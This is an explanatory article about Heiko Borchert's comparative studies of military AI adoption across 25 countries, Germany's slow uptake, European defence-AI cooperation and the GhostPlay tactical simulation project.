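# Heiko Borchert on military AI in Germany, Europe and beyond

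## Who is Heiko Borchert, and how does he compare national military AI programmes?

Heiko Borchert is a strategy consultant and researcher who studies how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). He co-directs the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, which belongs to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. With Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, he edited *The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of studies on the military use of AI in 25 countries. Borchert wrote the comparison of those countries himself, and he is known in this field mainly for that work.

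He also works for the defence industry and owns a consultancy, Borchert Consulting & Research AG. The Estonian think tank ICDS, in its conference speaker profile *Heiko Borchert* (2024), credits him with more than 25 years of experience in security and defence. He helped set up consortia under two European Union schemes: Permanent Structured Cooperation, in which groups of member states develop military capabilities together, and the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, a trial of EU funding for military research. According to ICDS, he was also "instrumental in several defence export campaigns" of major European arms companies. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, also lists him as an associate fellow at a security studies centre in Bonn and an expert for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies.

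These ties matter when he gives advice. Borchert has assembled consortia, so he knows how ministries and companies bargain, which few academics see from the inside. But he also argues that governments should treat renewing their defence industries as a strategic task and give it more attention, and companies like those he has worked for would gain from that. ICDS names neither the exporters nor their customers, so a reader of the profile cannot check whether a particular recommendation would benefit a particular client.

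### The observatory and its money

By 2022 Borchert and his co-editors were commissioning country studies for the observatory. Many authors had written about how AI might affect war, but information on what individual countries were doing was scattered, and few had compared it systematically. The observatory's remit extends beyond country studies. In *Master and Servant*, their study of Germany, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2023) list three streams of work: culture, concepts and organisational change in armed forces; current and future conflicts, with attention to what armies learn from using new technology; and the defence industry and how new technologies reshape it.

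The observatory operates within dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr's research centre for digitalisation and technology, which funds it. A body of the German armed forces therefore pays for research that assesses them, but Borchert has still called their spending on AI opaque.

*Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025) discusses AI tactics for enemy and friendly forces in naval combat. The university's publication records list both this study and the observatory's recent country studies under a project to build a simulation environment for AI-based tactical decisions at high speed. The project's description fits GhostPlay, a German project that uses simulation to let AI develop tactics for attack and defence. The observatory's comparisons of national programmes are therefore institutionally linked to a technical approach that Borchert thinks most armed forces neglect.

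The observatory was still active in August 2026, when Masuhr and Schaal (2026) published on what Germans think of military AI. Niklas Masuhr is a researcher at the observatory, and Gary Schaal holds the chair of political theory that publishes its studies.

### Defence AI and its three waves

Defence AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use, for tasks ranging from predicting when an engine will need repair to selecting targets. Most of the forces in the book use some version of a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2018, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Borchert sees a difficulty with this definition because almost all of these forces also insist that humans must always control the machine, and defining AI as machines doing human work invites disputes about that control. He points to an alternative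 from Christian Brandlhuber, his co-author on the naval study, who describes AI as hardware and software that reason to solutions nobody programmed in advance.

To sort the technology Borchert borrows a scheme of three "waves" from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.

In first-wave AI, human experts write down their knowledge as rules and the machine applies them. A simple military example would be an air-defence program that flags an aircraft as hostile if it approaches fast and sends no friendly identification signal.

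Second-wave AI learns statistical patterns from data to classify and predict. Project Maven, a US programme that analyses video and images for military intelligence, is an example.

Third-wave AI reasons in context and, in Borchert's account, also understands the consequences of its own actions and those of an adversary. He illustrates this kind of behaviour with the Valkyrie, an experimental pilotless US Air Force aircraft. In flight, the AI put the aircraft through a series of rolls that its operators had not expected and that made better use of its infrared sensors.

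Borchert's case for the third wave starts from the problems with relying on data. Consumer technology companies have plenty of data because users hand it over in return for services, but armies have little data about the wars they will fight, and what they have describes the past. Collecting and processing data also takes bandwidth, energy and computing power, which run short in wartime. Another problem is that tactical decisions come in sequences. For example, a warship that switches on its radar learns where the enemy is but gives away its own position, which limits what it can do next.

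Such sequences are often modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the decision-maker picks an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Each step earns a reward, and the aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that makes the expected total as large as possible, even if that means accepting a poor result now. An image classifier doesn't plan ahead in this way, because each picture is a separate problem. Borchert therefore wants second-wave systems judged by accuracy and false alarms, and systems that devise tactics judged by a measure such as exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain from the system's suboptimal moves.

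The distinction is useful, but the line between the second and third waves is less firm than he draws it. The Valkyrie's rolls show that a machine found a good manoeuvre nobody had foreseen, but not that it understood the consequences. Borchert also holds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has excelled in idealised games of perfect information. Yet one of the results he cites is DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, a game that hides the opponent's units from view. Large language models also fit the scheme badly, because they learn statistical patterns from data yet work through long chains of decisions. "Third wave" probably best describes a goal that existing methods approach to different degrees.

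### Twenty-five countries, six questions

Earlier comparisons were smaller. A 2023 volume edited by Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger had case studies of six countries and a chapter on Europe. More recently, UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, commissioned a comparison to inform future international agreements. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) covers the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and India. *The Very Long Game* also covers all six.

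Fourteen of the book's 25 countries belong to NATO or the EU: the United States, Canada, Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, Greece and Turkey. The others are Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine. The editors wanted established arms exporters as well as ambitious new ones, countries that others might take as models, and states at war or in contested regions. These criteria are sensible, but the resulting sample does not represent the world, since it includes no countries from Africa or Latin America and no Arab states. Borchert reports that AI already in service seems more common in NATO and EU countries, but these countries also make up more than half of the list.

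Each chapter follows six "lines of effort": how a country thinks about defence AI, develops it, organises for it, funds it, fields it and trains for it. Borchert took the idea from DOTMLPFI, a checklist that military planners use to see whether a new capability is complete. The letters stand for doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and interoperability. Such a list is useful because equipment alone achieves little, which matches Borchert's view that armed forces innovate only when concepts, culture and organisation change along with technology. His version divides materiel into development and fielding, adds funding, and drops the separate headings for leadership, facilities and interoperability.

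France shows how the scheme works. The answers below follow Borchert's summary and describe late 2023 and early 2024.

| Line of effort | France |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking | Planners fear falling behind, and as an independent nuclear power France tries to chart its own course |
| Developing | The government regards defence AI as a sovereign industrial capability |
| Organising | The ministry has a coordination unit, the services have AI coordinators, and a public-private partnership called ARTEMIS.IA builds tools for analysing large volumes of defence data |
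| Funding | Defence AI has its own procurement programme, but traditional hardware projects keep research money and equipment money in separate budgets |
| Fielding | Uses include precision strike, in line with France's missile arsenal |
| Training | Companies help to train the industrial workforce, and a digital reserve pools experts for times of need |

The first two rows are what a reader would learn from strategy papers. The later rows show two problems. ARTEMIS.IA was supposed to pick the best proposals through competition, but loopholes in its design let participants get around it. The split budget suits a vehicle, which engineers finish developing before the army buys it, much better than software, which they keep changing after delivery. Neither problem has much to do with the quality of French algorithms, so a comparison of technology alone would miss both.

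The evidence for such answers comes from open sources and expert interviews. Open sources are weighted towards what ministries and companies choose to publish, so the comparison can miss secret systems entirely.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Borchert acknowledges several weaknesses. The studies are a snapshot, and most of what they describe dates from before spring 2024. His summary sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can make a country look more advanced than it is. A tally of how many countries use AI for air defence, for example, therefore counts a trial the same as a system in daily service.

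Borchert concludes that ranking countries by how much they spend on military AI is useless. Annual figures range from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars in some countries to nearly five billion dollars in the United States, and governments define the categories differently. When AI is bought as part of a larger weapon, its share of the price is almost impossible to find in public documents. Borchert instead proposes a common classification of spending that would record inputs (computing, data, simulation, software), how well the resulting models perform, and what changes in the field, such as whether an air-defence battery hits more targets with less ammunition. When the book was published, no such classification was internationally accepted.

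Borchert does not list one more weakness, which is that the summary's sorting of countries into groups takes judgement. For example, he distinguishes human-centric countries, where AI assists people who stay in charge, from technology-centric ones, where it serves to make machines act on their own. He mentions Estonia among the human-centric countries and later among those that take no clear side. Both descriptions may be fair, but counts of the countries in each group are less certain than a table makes them look.

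Military readers have received the book well. In *Book Review*, published in the *Australian Army Journal* in 2025, Hamilton and Hepworth call it the most comprehensive analysis of its type to date. They also describe the 25 countries as a representative sample, which the selection doesn't support. They share Borchert's worry that data from past operations is unlikely to resemble the next deployment and that an enemy will try to corrupt it. Borchert wants to move on to third-wave systems, but Hamilton and Hepworth would keep the data-centred approach and bring it closer to the front, with specialists at the tactical level who adapt the software to a particular unit's needs. They also caution that synthetic data, which developers generate to fill the gaps, still depends on assumptions about future enemies. That caution applies equally to Borchert's preferred approach, in which an AI learns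 tactics in a simulator.

The same review shows how quickly the book's snapshot became outdated. The reviewers add that after the book came out, Ukraine said it had used AI on some of the drones that struck Russian airfields in Operation Spider's Web, including after operators lost the signal.

Borchert (2025) reported that the book had been accessed more than 300,000 times by October 2025. It is free to download, and not every access means someone read it, but the number is large for an academic volume on defence. NATO lists the book as a resource on an education portal.

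### The studies since 2024

The observatory resumed the series in the summer of 2025 with studies that fill some of the gaps in the original list. *An underdeveloped strategic necessity* (Ali, 2025) covers Pakistan, whose rival India was already in the book. *Guarding the alliance's eastern frontiers* (Lipka, Wernik and Dzięgiel, 2025) covers Poland, and *A careful walk on thin ice* (Ario Bimo and Jatmiko, 2025) covers Indonesia. Comparisons with the older chapters have to allow for the dates, because comparing Pakistan in 2025 with India in early 2024 mixes differences between the countries with more than a year of change in the technology.

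Borchert wrote the study of the Arab Gulf states himself. *Bonds That Separate*, released in October 2025, covers Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in one volume. In *The Very Long Game* he had looked at the countries selling arms to the region. China, Russia and Turkey all had ambitious plans to export arms to the wider Middle East, and he thought they could set the pace at which defence AI spreads there. The Gulf is one of the world's largest markets for imported weapons, so his background in export campaigns is more relevant to this study than to most of his others, both as expertise and as a possible conflict of interest.

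## What did he find in 25 countries, and why is European cooperation hard?

In late 2023 and early 2024, the countries covered in *The Very Long Game* had different reasons for wanting defence AI but used it in much the same way. Borchert found that most wanted to improve what their forces already did. They hoped to process growing volumes of data, decide faster and act before an opponent could react. Few had specified exactly what AI should achieve, and most were not looking for new missions it might make possible.

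### Three motives

Some countries pursue defence AI because of a particular threat. The clearest pair is China and the United States, which see each other as their main challenger. Borchert also names Russia and Ukraine, Greece and Turkey, India, Israel, Iran, Taiwan, and Japan and South Korea, which both worry about China and North Korea.

Other countries, including France, Italy, Denmark and Greece, mainly fear falling behind. Greece also has a second motive because its armed forces were underfunded for years after the 2008 financial crisis.

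The remaining motive is a general wish for more capability. Borchert writes that most countries fall into this group, but he lists twelve under threats and three more under the fear of falling behind, which leaves ten of the 25: Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. "Most" is right only if it includes countries that also have a stronger motive. The distinction still helps to explain why some programmes lack focus, because a ministry with no particular opponent in mind tends to try out many applications and set vaguer priorities.

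### One cell out of four

Borchert sorts the countries into a two-by-two matrix, based on whether their approach is human-centric or technology-centric and whether they rely on data-driven, second-wave AI or context-aware, third-wave AI. He puts all 25 countries in the same cell.

| | Data-driven AI | Context-aware AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology-centric | Machines find patterns in data and act on them largely by themselves: no country | Machines work out tactics and carry them out largely by themselves: no country |
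| Human-centric | AI finds patterns in data and people decide: all 25 countries | AI works out tactics and people decide: no country |

He infers that surprises are unlikely while rivals share the same mindset.

His remarks on individual countries fit the matrix less neatly, and only about half of the 25 fit both labels without some qualification. Turkey wants to use AI to make its drones and other uncrewed systems autonomous, and its engineers argue that connecting machines to each other is easier than connecting them to people. Ukraine had declared machine autonomy a development priority because radio links to human pilots often fail in combat. Borchert describes eight more countries as undecided between the human-centric and technology-centric approaches: Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Iran, Russia, Singapore, Sweden and Taiwan. On the other question, only the United States had officially explored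 third-wave AI, through DARPA programmes.

The matrix makes more sense as a description of what armed forces mostly did in early 2024 than of what they wanted to do. Machine autonomy was still largely an aim in Turkey and Ukraine, and DARPA's research had not yet changed how the American services worked. But shared practice is weaker evidence that surprises are unlikely than a shared mindset would be, because countries with different aims can soon start to act differently. The right-hand column is also empty partly because Borchert defines third-wave AI so strictly that probably no fielded system met the definition.

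His list of countries likely to leave the cell is probably more useful. He expects the United States to move first, citing Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field swarms of uncrewed systems. China would then follow to keep up. Chinese researchers had already tried using large language models to control swarms, though he doubts that the method would work in a real battle. He expects Ukraine, Israel and Turkey to move towards machine autonomy. South Korea and Iran might do the same, to make up for ageing populations and shrinking forces. Iran has another reason, because more automation might prevent errors like the one in 2020, when one of its air-defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake.

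### Data that armies do not have

All 25 countries called data their most important strategic asset. Borchert thinks they took this idea from consumer technology companies without noticing why it works there. Those companies have so much data that they can train a system on examples until it reproduces the behaviour they want, instead of paying engineers to describe how something works.

Armed forces copy the method by collecting data, pooling it on a central platform and training on it, although their data is scarce and describes the past. A log of radar contacts, for instance, records what an enemy aircraft did, but not the physics that determines what else it could do. The central platform saves money in peacetime, but in war it depends on links that the enemy will jam. Borchert would put more effort into mathematical models and simulators, in which a learning system generates its own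 data by trying things out, and into decentralised systems that keep working when they lose contact.

Kunertova (2026) writes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, that NATO was still following the data-centred approach two years later. Like Borchert, she worries that noisy data can leave commanders more confused than before, and that forces that rely on data have more to lose from jamming. But her remedy is more modest than his. She wants NATO to keep its digital systems and rehearse backup ways of passing on information.

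A project from October 2026 counts partly against Borchert. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that predicts which types of drone Russia will use near the front, and where and when. The model learns from past attacks and the weather, so it is the kind of second-wave system that Borchert thinks armies rely on too much. Its developers tested it on real data and prepared it for use in the Ukrainian army's systems.

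Ukraine has the data for this because Russia attacks every day. The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for armies at peace, since an army in a long war can collect enough data for some tasks. His point about the past still applies, because the forecasts may get worse whenever Russian units change their habits. The same project produced a second model that is closer to what he recommends. According to InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили ШІ-моделі для атак БпЛА та артилерії* (2026), it generates and analyses possible courses of action for the artillery, but it was still a prototype being tested.

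### What armies develop and what they use

The AI that countries were developing differed from the AI that they had in service. Borchert's tallies give this picture:

| Use | In development | In service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncrewed systems, mostly for surveillance | The most common priority | The most common use |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | Among the main priorities | Almost half of the countries |
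| Precision strike | Fewer countries than already use it | More countries than list it as a priority |
| Situational awareness and command | Among the main priorities | Fewer countries than are developing it |
| Border security | No country | Greece, India, Iran, Turkey and the United Kingdom |
| Devising tactics | Few countries | No country |

Borchert suggests that border surveillance may be missing from the development column because the technology is already mature. By contrast, few countries had got AI past the laboratory in command and tactics, the areas where it would change how an army fights.

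He explains the gap with two "valleys of death". The first, well known in business, lies between an idea and a product ready for sale. The second lies inside the defence ministry, between a finished research project and a procurement programme with its own budget. Most countries fielded AI through experiments and single projects, and few of these became official programmes. Even the United States, with far more money than anyone else, struggled with both valleys.

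Many ministries set up AI units to help projects advance. Finland decided against one and spread the work over existing departments, while South Korea designated an experimental unit in each service. Borchert thought it too early to tell whether the new units worked. Canada's defence bureaucracy was so fragmented that the armed forces could hardly use AI properly.

NATO later avoided both valleys by buying a finished product. In March 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and helps commanders with intelligence, targeting and planning. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the purchase took only six months, one of the fastest in the alliance's history, and that nine NATO nations were already using the software. Putting it into service took longer, and NATO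 (2026) dates its full technical operational capability to 22 June 2026, about 15 months after the purchase. NATO could buy the system this quickly because the United States had already paid for its development and NATO held no competition.

### No country is a disruptor

Borchert was surprised to find no real disruptor among the 25 countries. Governments talked about unconventional thinking, but none wanted to be the first to act differently, because nobody knew whether the advantage of moving early would outweigh the risk. The war in Ukraine fitted this pattern in early 2024, when Russia and Ukraine were using AI for nearly the same tasks. He therefore found it hard to see how either could gain much from it.

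Authoritarian governments were no exception. Borchert thinks many countries overrate China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of channelling commercial technology into the armed forces, when they treat it as the standard to match. China's established arms industry can keep newcomers out, as elsewhere, and rulers who care most about staying in power rarely take risks on immature technology.

The finding has a logical weakness, because Borchert also writes that disruption usually becomes visible only in retrospect. By that standard, a survey of current practice could hardly have found a disruptor even if there had been one. He does make the claim easier to test by naming two developments that would count as game-changing, a move to third-wave AI and a loosening of the rule that a human must stay in the loop. Ukraine's reported use of drones that fly on to their targets after losing the operator's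 signal comes close to the second.

He was equally surprised that digital success in civilian life does not carry over into armies. Estonia is famous for its online public services, but its military is conservative and focuses on immediate needs, which slows the adoption of AI. Taiwan's commercial technology firms and its arms makers work separately, and South Korean technology firms find the defence sector unattractive. India has plenty of AI talent but less innovation. Only the Estonian case is evidence about public services, because the others concern commercial technology and skills. In all these cases, outsiders find the defence sector hard to enter, which is one reason Borchert calls on governments to renew their defence industries.

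### Following the United States

American allies in Europe and Asia take many of their ideas about defence AI from the United States. They borrow concepts such as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services, and they reorganise their ministries along American lines. This makes it easier to fight alongside American forces, but copying can also go wrong. Taiwan modelled an AI pilot on a DARPA contest in simulated air combat, and the book's chapter on Taiwan calls the project "far-reaching but conceptually ill-informed".

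Borchert's comparison treated closeness to the United States mainly as a help to cooperation, but American policy has since changed. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) recalls that European allies expected American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, to stay within the principles of responsible use that the alliance had begun to agree on. The second Trump administration has put speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. An ally that copies American practice to work smoothly with American forces may now come into conflict with its own rules.

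### Shared money and sovereign algorithms

European countries could depend less on the United States if they developed more technology together. Borchert found that projects funded by the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development, played a key role in defence AI in Estonia, Finland, Greece, Italy and Spain. The fund has supported 224 projects with around €4 billion since 2021, across all kinds of defence technology, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025).

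In April 2026 the Commission chose another 57 projects worth €1.07 billion, with drones and autonomy among the priorities. Defense News (2026) reports 634 participating organisations from 26 member states and Norway. On average, each project is worth less than €19 million and has at least eleven participants. France, Italy, Germany and Spain dominate, though CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, finds smaller states increasingly active. Spreading money this widely builds contacts and political support, but it also leaves each project with many partners to satisfy. Because the fund supports research and development, a successful project still needs governments willing to buy the result, which is Borchert's second valley of death.

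Ownership is harder to agree on than funding. Borchert lists Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as countries that treat defence AI as a sovereign industrial capability, meaning one they want to control themselves. The Dutch government goes especially far, letting only TNO, a state-owned research organisation, write algorithms closely tied to how its forces plan and carry out certain operations. If eleven partners build an algorithm together, their governments must agree on who owns it and who may change it.

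Countries also have different rules on data. Ukraine combines information from all kinds of sources, and Western observers admire the results. Borchert warns that privacy and data-sharing laws would make this impossible in most EU and NATO countries. A joint system may therefore have to follow the strictest partner's rules.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is more hopeful. In February 2026, Report's *Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) quoted her as telling the Munich Security Conference that AI could help Europe's many different tanks, jets and ships work together. Software can translate between systems only if their owners open up the data and interfaces. Borchert's evidence suggests that governments will guard the most important data and interfaces most closely.

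NATO's experience with Maven partly supports each of them. The alliance now has a working platform for sharing data across borders, so national rules have not blocked cooperation altogether. The dispute is now over who supplies the platform. The Wald Brief's commentary *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* describes French anger at handing combat data to an American company. The Ukrainian forecasting model avoided most of these problems. It had a narrow task, and the army that needed the forecasts was already fighting the drones in question.

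Borchert concentrated on friction between countries, but others describe friction between NATO and the EU, the organisations that are supposed to reduce it. GLOBSEC, a think tank, observes that NATO puts interoperability first while the EU puts sovereignty and industry first, and it fears an "unmanaged decoupling" of their AI systems. In *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*, Spatafora (2026) explains that the two organisations coordinate mostly at staff level because they have different members and worry about duplicating each other's work.

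### Foreign algorithms inside national systems

Much defence AI comes built into imported weapons. Borchert calls this "learning by procuring" and finds it even in countries with strong arms industries, such as Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They get AI by buying American and Israeli systems such as the F-35 fighter, the Reaper drone and the Arrow missile-defence system.

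His best example comes from Finland. In May 2023 Moshe Patel, who directed Israel's missile-defence organisation, said in Washington that Israel would put its air-defence algorithms "inside the Finnish command and control". A command system helps to decide what to shoot at and when, so foreign software there is close to the core of national defence. Borchert asks how far a country should let such algorithms into its systems, and how much say the buyer will have in adjusting them. He also expects imported AI to crowd out domestic products.

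By 2026 the European debate had widened from weapons to the software and models behind them. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) describes AI as three layers: data centres and chips at the bottom, general models in the middle, and applications such as battlefield analysis on top. A European replacement for Palantir would end reliance on an American supplier in the top layer, but it might still run on American models and an American cloud.

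Europe had a warning about the middle layer in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The episode showed that access can end suddenly for reasons unrelated to the customer, a risk that Borchert's questions about calibration and control don't cover. It was short and concerned commercial models, so it doesn't show that the United States would disable an ally's air defence.

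Some governments had already begun looking for alternatives. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the Dutch parliament wants a replacement for Palantir within two years, and that the French army has tried out its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. Investors put nearly $9 billion into European defence technology companies in 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund (2026).

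But Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's system for now, according to Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernisation (*Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*, The European Conservative, May 2026). To reduce the risk of relying on one supplier, he favours pushing companies towards compatible systems, so that members can switch. That seems more achievable than replacing every layer at once, and Europe has some competitive products. Borchert notes that the armed forces of at least seven countries, including the United States, use SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic.

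Governments also mean different things by "sovereignty". In *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech*, Sylvia lists several things the word can refer to, including where the servers are, whose law applies, whether the service can be interrupted and whether domestic industry benefits. An American cloud in a Dutch data centre would keep the servers in Europe but might still be subject to American law. Countries that disagree about what sovereignty requires will struggle to write a common specification, even if all of them want a European product.

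### Free movement for cleared experts

Joint projects are also hard to staff because every country is short of AI specialists who can work on secret systems. Armed forces compete for them with arms manufacturers and with commercial technology companies that pay more. Yet most of the countries in the book concentrated on teaching soldiers to handle AI, which does little to increase the number of developers.

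Borchert proposes that a group of partner countries manage such talent together. They would clear experts for sensitive work on defence AI, and those experts could then move freely between members, as travellers do in Europe's Schengen area. He thinks this would appeal particularly to reservists with civilian careers in AI. National defence academies would offer courses for experts from all member countries, and start-up centres would pass knowledge to new companies.

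The plan would suit European Defence Fund projects, whose many partners have to staff sensitive work across borders. But governments would have to trust each other's security checks even for work on algorithms that they call sovereign. The American order of June 2026 shows that a government may instead go as far as shutting out a company's own foreign employees. Free movement also wouldn't create new experts, and it might draw existing ones from Estonia or Greece to better-paid jobs in larger countries. The smaller members that depend most on European projects would then have reason to ask for something in return, such as a share of the training budget.

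## Why does he think Germany has been slow to adopt military AI, and is that still true?

Borchert attributes Germany's slowness mainly to politics. In *Master and Servant* (2023), he and his colleagues argued that German governments care more about whether military force is acceptable at home than about what it achieves, and that this shapes even their decisions about software. Since then, Germany has ordered AI for reconnaissance and electronic warfare, as well as its first attack drones. Its reluctance to buy weapons has faded much faster than its procedures have sped up.

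### Legitimacy before effect

The argument starts from structural pacifism, a concept Verbovszky developed in his doctoral thesis. After 1945 West Germany defined itself against its authoritarian past, and its politicians drew three lessons that their successors still invoke: never again war, never again alone, never again Auschwitz. These lessons can conflict. If allies ask for German troops to help stop a massacre, the first is a reason to refuse and the other two are reasons to agree.

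The chancellery, five ministries, the coalition parties and even small groups of members of parliament can hold up a decision on such conflicts. Before a committee discusses a proposal, officials therefore shape it so that everyone can accept it, a practice that Borchert and colleagues call "reverse consensus". A proposal that gets through this process may have little military use. The Foreign Office leads on deployments and the finance ministry on the budget, so money for equipment tends to arrive after operations have shown the need for it.

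The "master" in the study's title is the existing procedures, and officers have to fit every new idea into them. AI is the "servant", a tool for people who always stay in charge. Three decades of political neglect made the problem worse, because planners couldn't ask for technology they didn't know about. They also had to describe what they needed without naming a technology. A planner might ask for earlier warning of an attack, for example, but not say whether it should come from better radar or better software. This keeps the choice of supplier open, but it gives companies little reason to develop AI for the armed forces.

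### Vague goals and separate services

The German government's AI strategy of 2018 and its update of 2020 left out defence. The defence ministry filled the gap in 2019 with a concept paper, which suggested that AI might revolutionise parts of warfare. But the paper didn't specify which capabilities AI should improve or by how much, and it recommended broad pilot projects instead. It also stated that "the Bundeswehr is not the driver of AI-related innovation". Borchert and colleagues think this sentence did real damage, because it signalled to companies that they shouldn't expect demanding orders from the armed forces. The ministry planned a more detailed implementation strategy for the end of 2023 but had not published it by January 2024.

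Without a common goal, the services developed very different ambitions:

| Service | Ambition for AI | Situation in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | Faster decisions and better coordination of sensors and weapons | Had a position paper from 2019 and was planning a digitalisation centre with its own software developers |
| Air force | Expected its methods of command to be inadequate within 15 years without AI | One desk officer was responsible for the subject |
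| Navy | AI had played only a minor role | Had earlier removed advanced technology from ships to save money, but had a new commissioner for innovation |
| Cyber and information service | Analysing data for a shared picture of the battlefield | An electronic warfare battalion had its own AI laboratory |

The ministry's IT directorate wanted a common technical base for AI, but the services hesitated to contribute because they might lose money for their own projects. Borchert and colleagues describe the result as "local kingdoms" that shared too little information.

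Most of the projects they examined supported command or reconnaissance. Officials found it politically easier to defend AI that provides a shared picture of the battlefield than AI that makes strikes more accurate. AI already in service included a program that warns of crises using more than 60 indicators, and radar warning receivers that protect helicopters. There were exceptions. Air force missiles also used image processing to ignore decoys, and several projects covered the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to hitting it.

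### Researchers who stay out

More than 70 German universities have adopted civil clauses, voluntary rules against defence research and cooperation with the arms industry. The German Research Center for AI, one of the country's oldest AI institutes, also stays out of defence. The armed forces therefore gained little directly when the government decided to fund 100 new AI professorships. Around 400 companies in the German AI Association followed a similar rule, although Borchert and colleagues heard rumours in 2023 that the association would soon drop it.

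The Fraunhofer Society, the German Aerospace Center and the two Bundeswehr universities did most of the defence research. The clauses bind universities but not their graduates, so they probably limit joint research more than recruitment.

### The case for caution

Some senior officers defend human control on ethical and military grounds. Borchert and colleagues cite Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the air force, who rejected autonomous weapons "we can no longer control". Rear Admiral Christian Bock, who directed education at the staff college, and a co-author argued that AI cannot replace human values, experience, trust or the ability to surprise. The point about surprise is military as well as moral, since an enemy can prepare for a commander whose decisions are predictable.

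One interviewee said the purpose of defence AI was "humanitarian precision", meaning fast and accurate force that a cautious society can accept. On this view, legitimacy is part of effectiveness, because armed forces get little use from a weapon that parliament won't let them deploy. Borchert and his co-authors object that the German debate concentrates on lethal autonomous weapons, which are only one application of defence AI. The officers have a good case against machines that nobody can control, but it doesn't explain why the ministry also failed to set clear goals for maintenance forecasts or sonar analysis, where the ethical risks are much smaller.

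### The €50 million estimate

Borchert and colleagues estimated that the ministry spent around €50 million a year on developing AI software. They built up the figure from four parts:

| Part | Amount per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three projects at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg | €5–7.5 million | Four-year budgets of €20–30 million in total |
| MissionLab at the Bundeswehr university in Munich | About €5 million | A total budget of around €20 million |
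| AI for the combat aircraft at the centre of FCAS, the Future Combat Air System | A "lower two-digit million amount" | Speculation, in their own word |
| Reserve for unknown projects | The remainder | Assumption |

The two university items come to €10–12.5 million, or 20–25% of the total. The other €37.5–40 million is speculation and reserve. If the aircraft work cost €10 million a year, the reserve would be at least €27.5 million, more than half of the estimate, and if it cost €20 million, the reserve would still be at least €17.5 million.

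Even the university projects don't all clearly count as military AI. One of the Hamburg projects diagnoses faults on the International Space Station, and another tests how well uncrewed systems withstand electromagnetic interference, which only partly involves AI. However, the estimate leaves out AI that came built into finished weapons. A footnote calls the total a "rough estimate", but the study's summary gives the figure without that warning. The figure is probably good enough to show that Germany was spending tens of millions of euros a year, not hundreds of millions, but it is too rough to measure growth from one year to the next.

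### GhostPlay

The third Hamburg project in the estimate is GhostPlay. According to a press release from the sensor maker HENSOLDT (2021), one of the partners, it would run until the end of 2024, funded by the Bundeswehr's research centre dtec.bw. The developers built a detailed digital copy of a battlefield, with terrain, weather, sensors and weapons. AI-controlled attackers and defenders fight each other there many times and learn from the results. GhostPlay generates the enemy's tactics automatically, whereas in older simulations people usually have to script the enemy's main moves, which limits how many situations they can study.

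The army's concept development office used it for a study called Wild Hornets, about small drones that helicopters launch against air defences. In *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal report on more than 1.2 million simulated runs set in part of the Bavarian countryside. A swarm of 12 to 16 drones that divided tasks among themselves was more likely to succeed than 100 drones that couldn't. Good air defences destroyed large, badly used swarms fairly easily.

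The project also produced a new way for drones to search for targets. They start with the probability that the target is in each place and update it as they search, instead of flying over the area in parallel lines, which an enemy can predict. In the standard form of this method, if a place has probability *p* and a drone would spot a target there with probability *d*, a search that finds nothing lowers the place's probability to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 30% and *d* is 80%, it falls to about 8%, and another place that started at 20% rises to about 26%. The drones then search where the target is now more likely to be.

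In May 2024 the team showed parts of the tactic on a real drone swarm. But the simulated attacks relied on drones flying very low, and Borchert and colleagues say that, according to public information, this was not yet possible.

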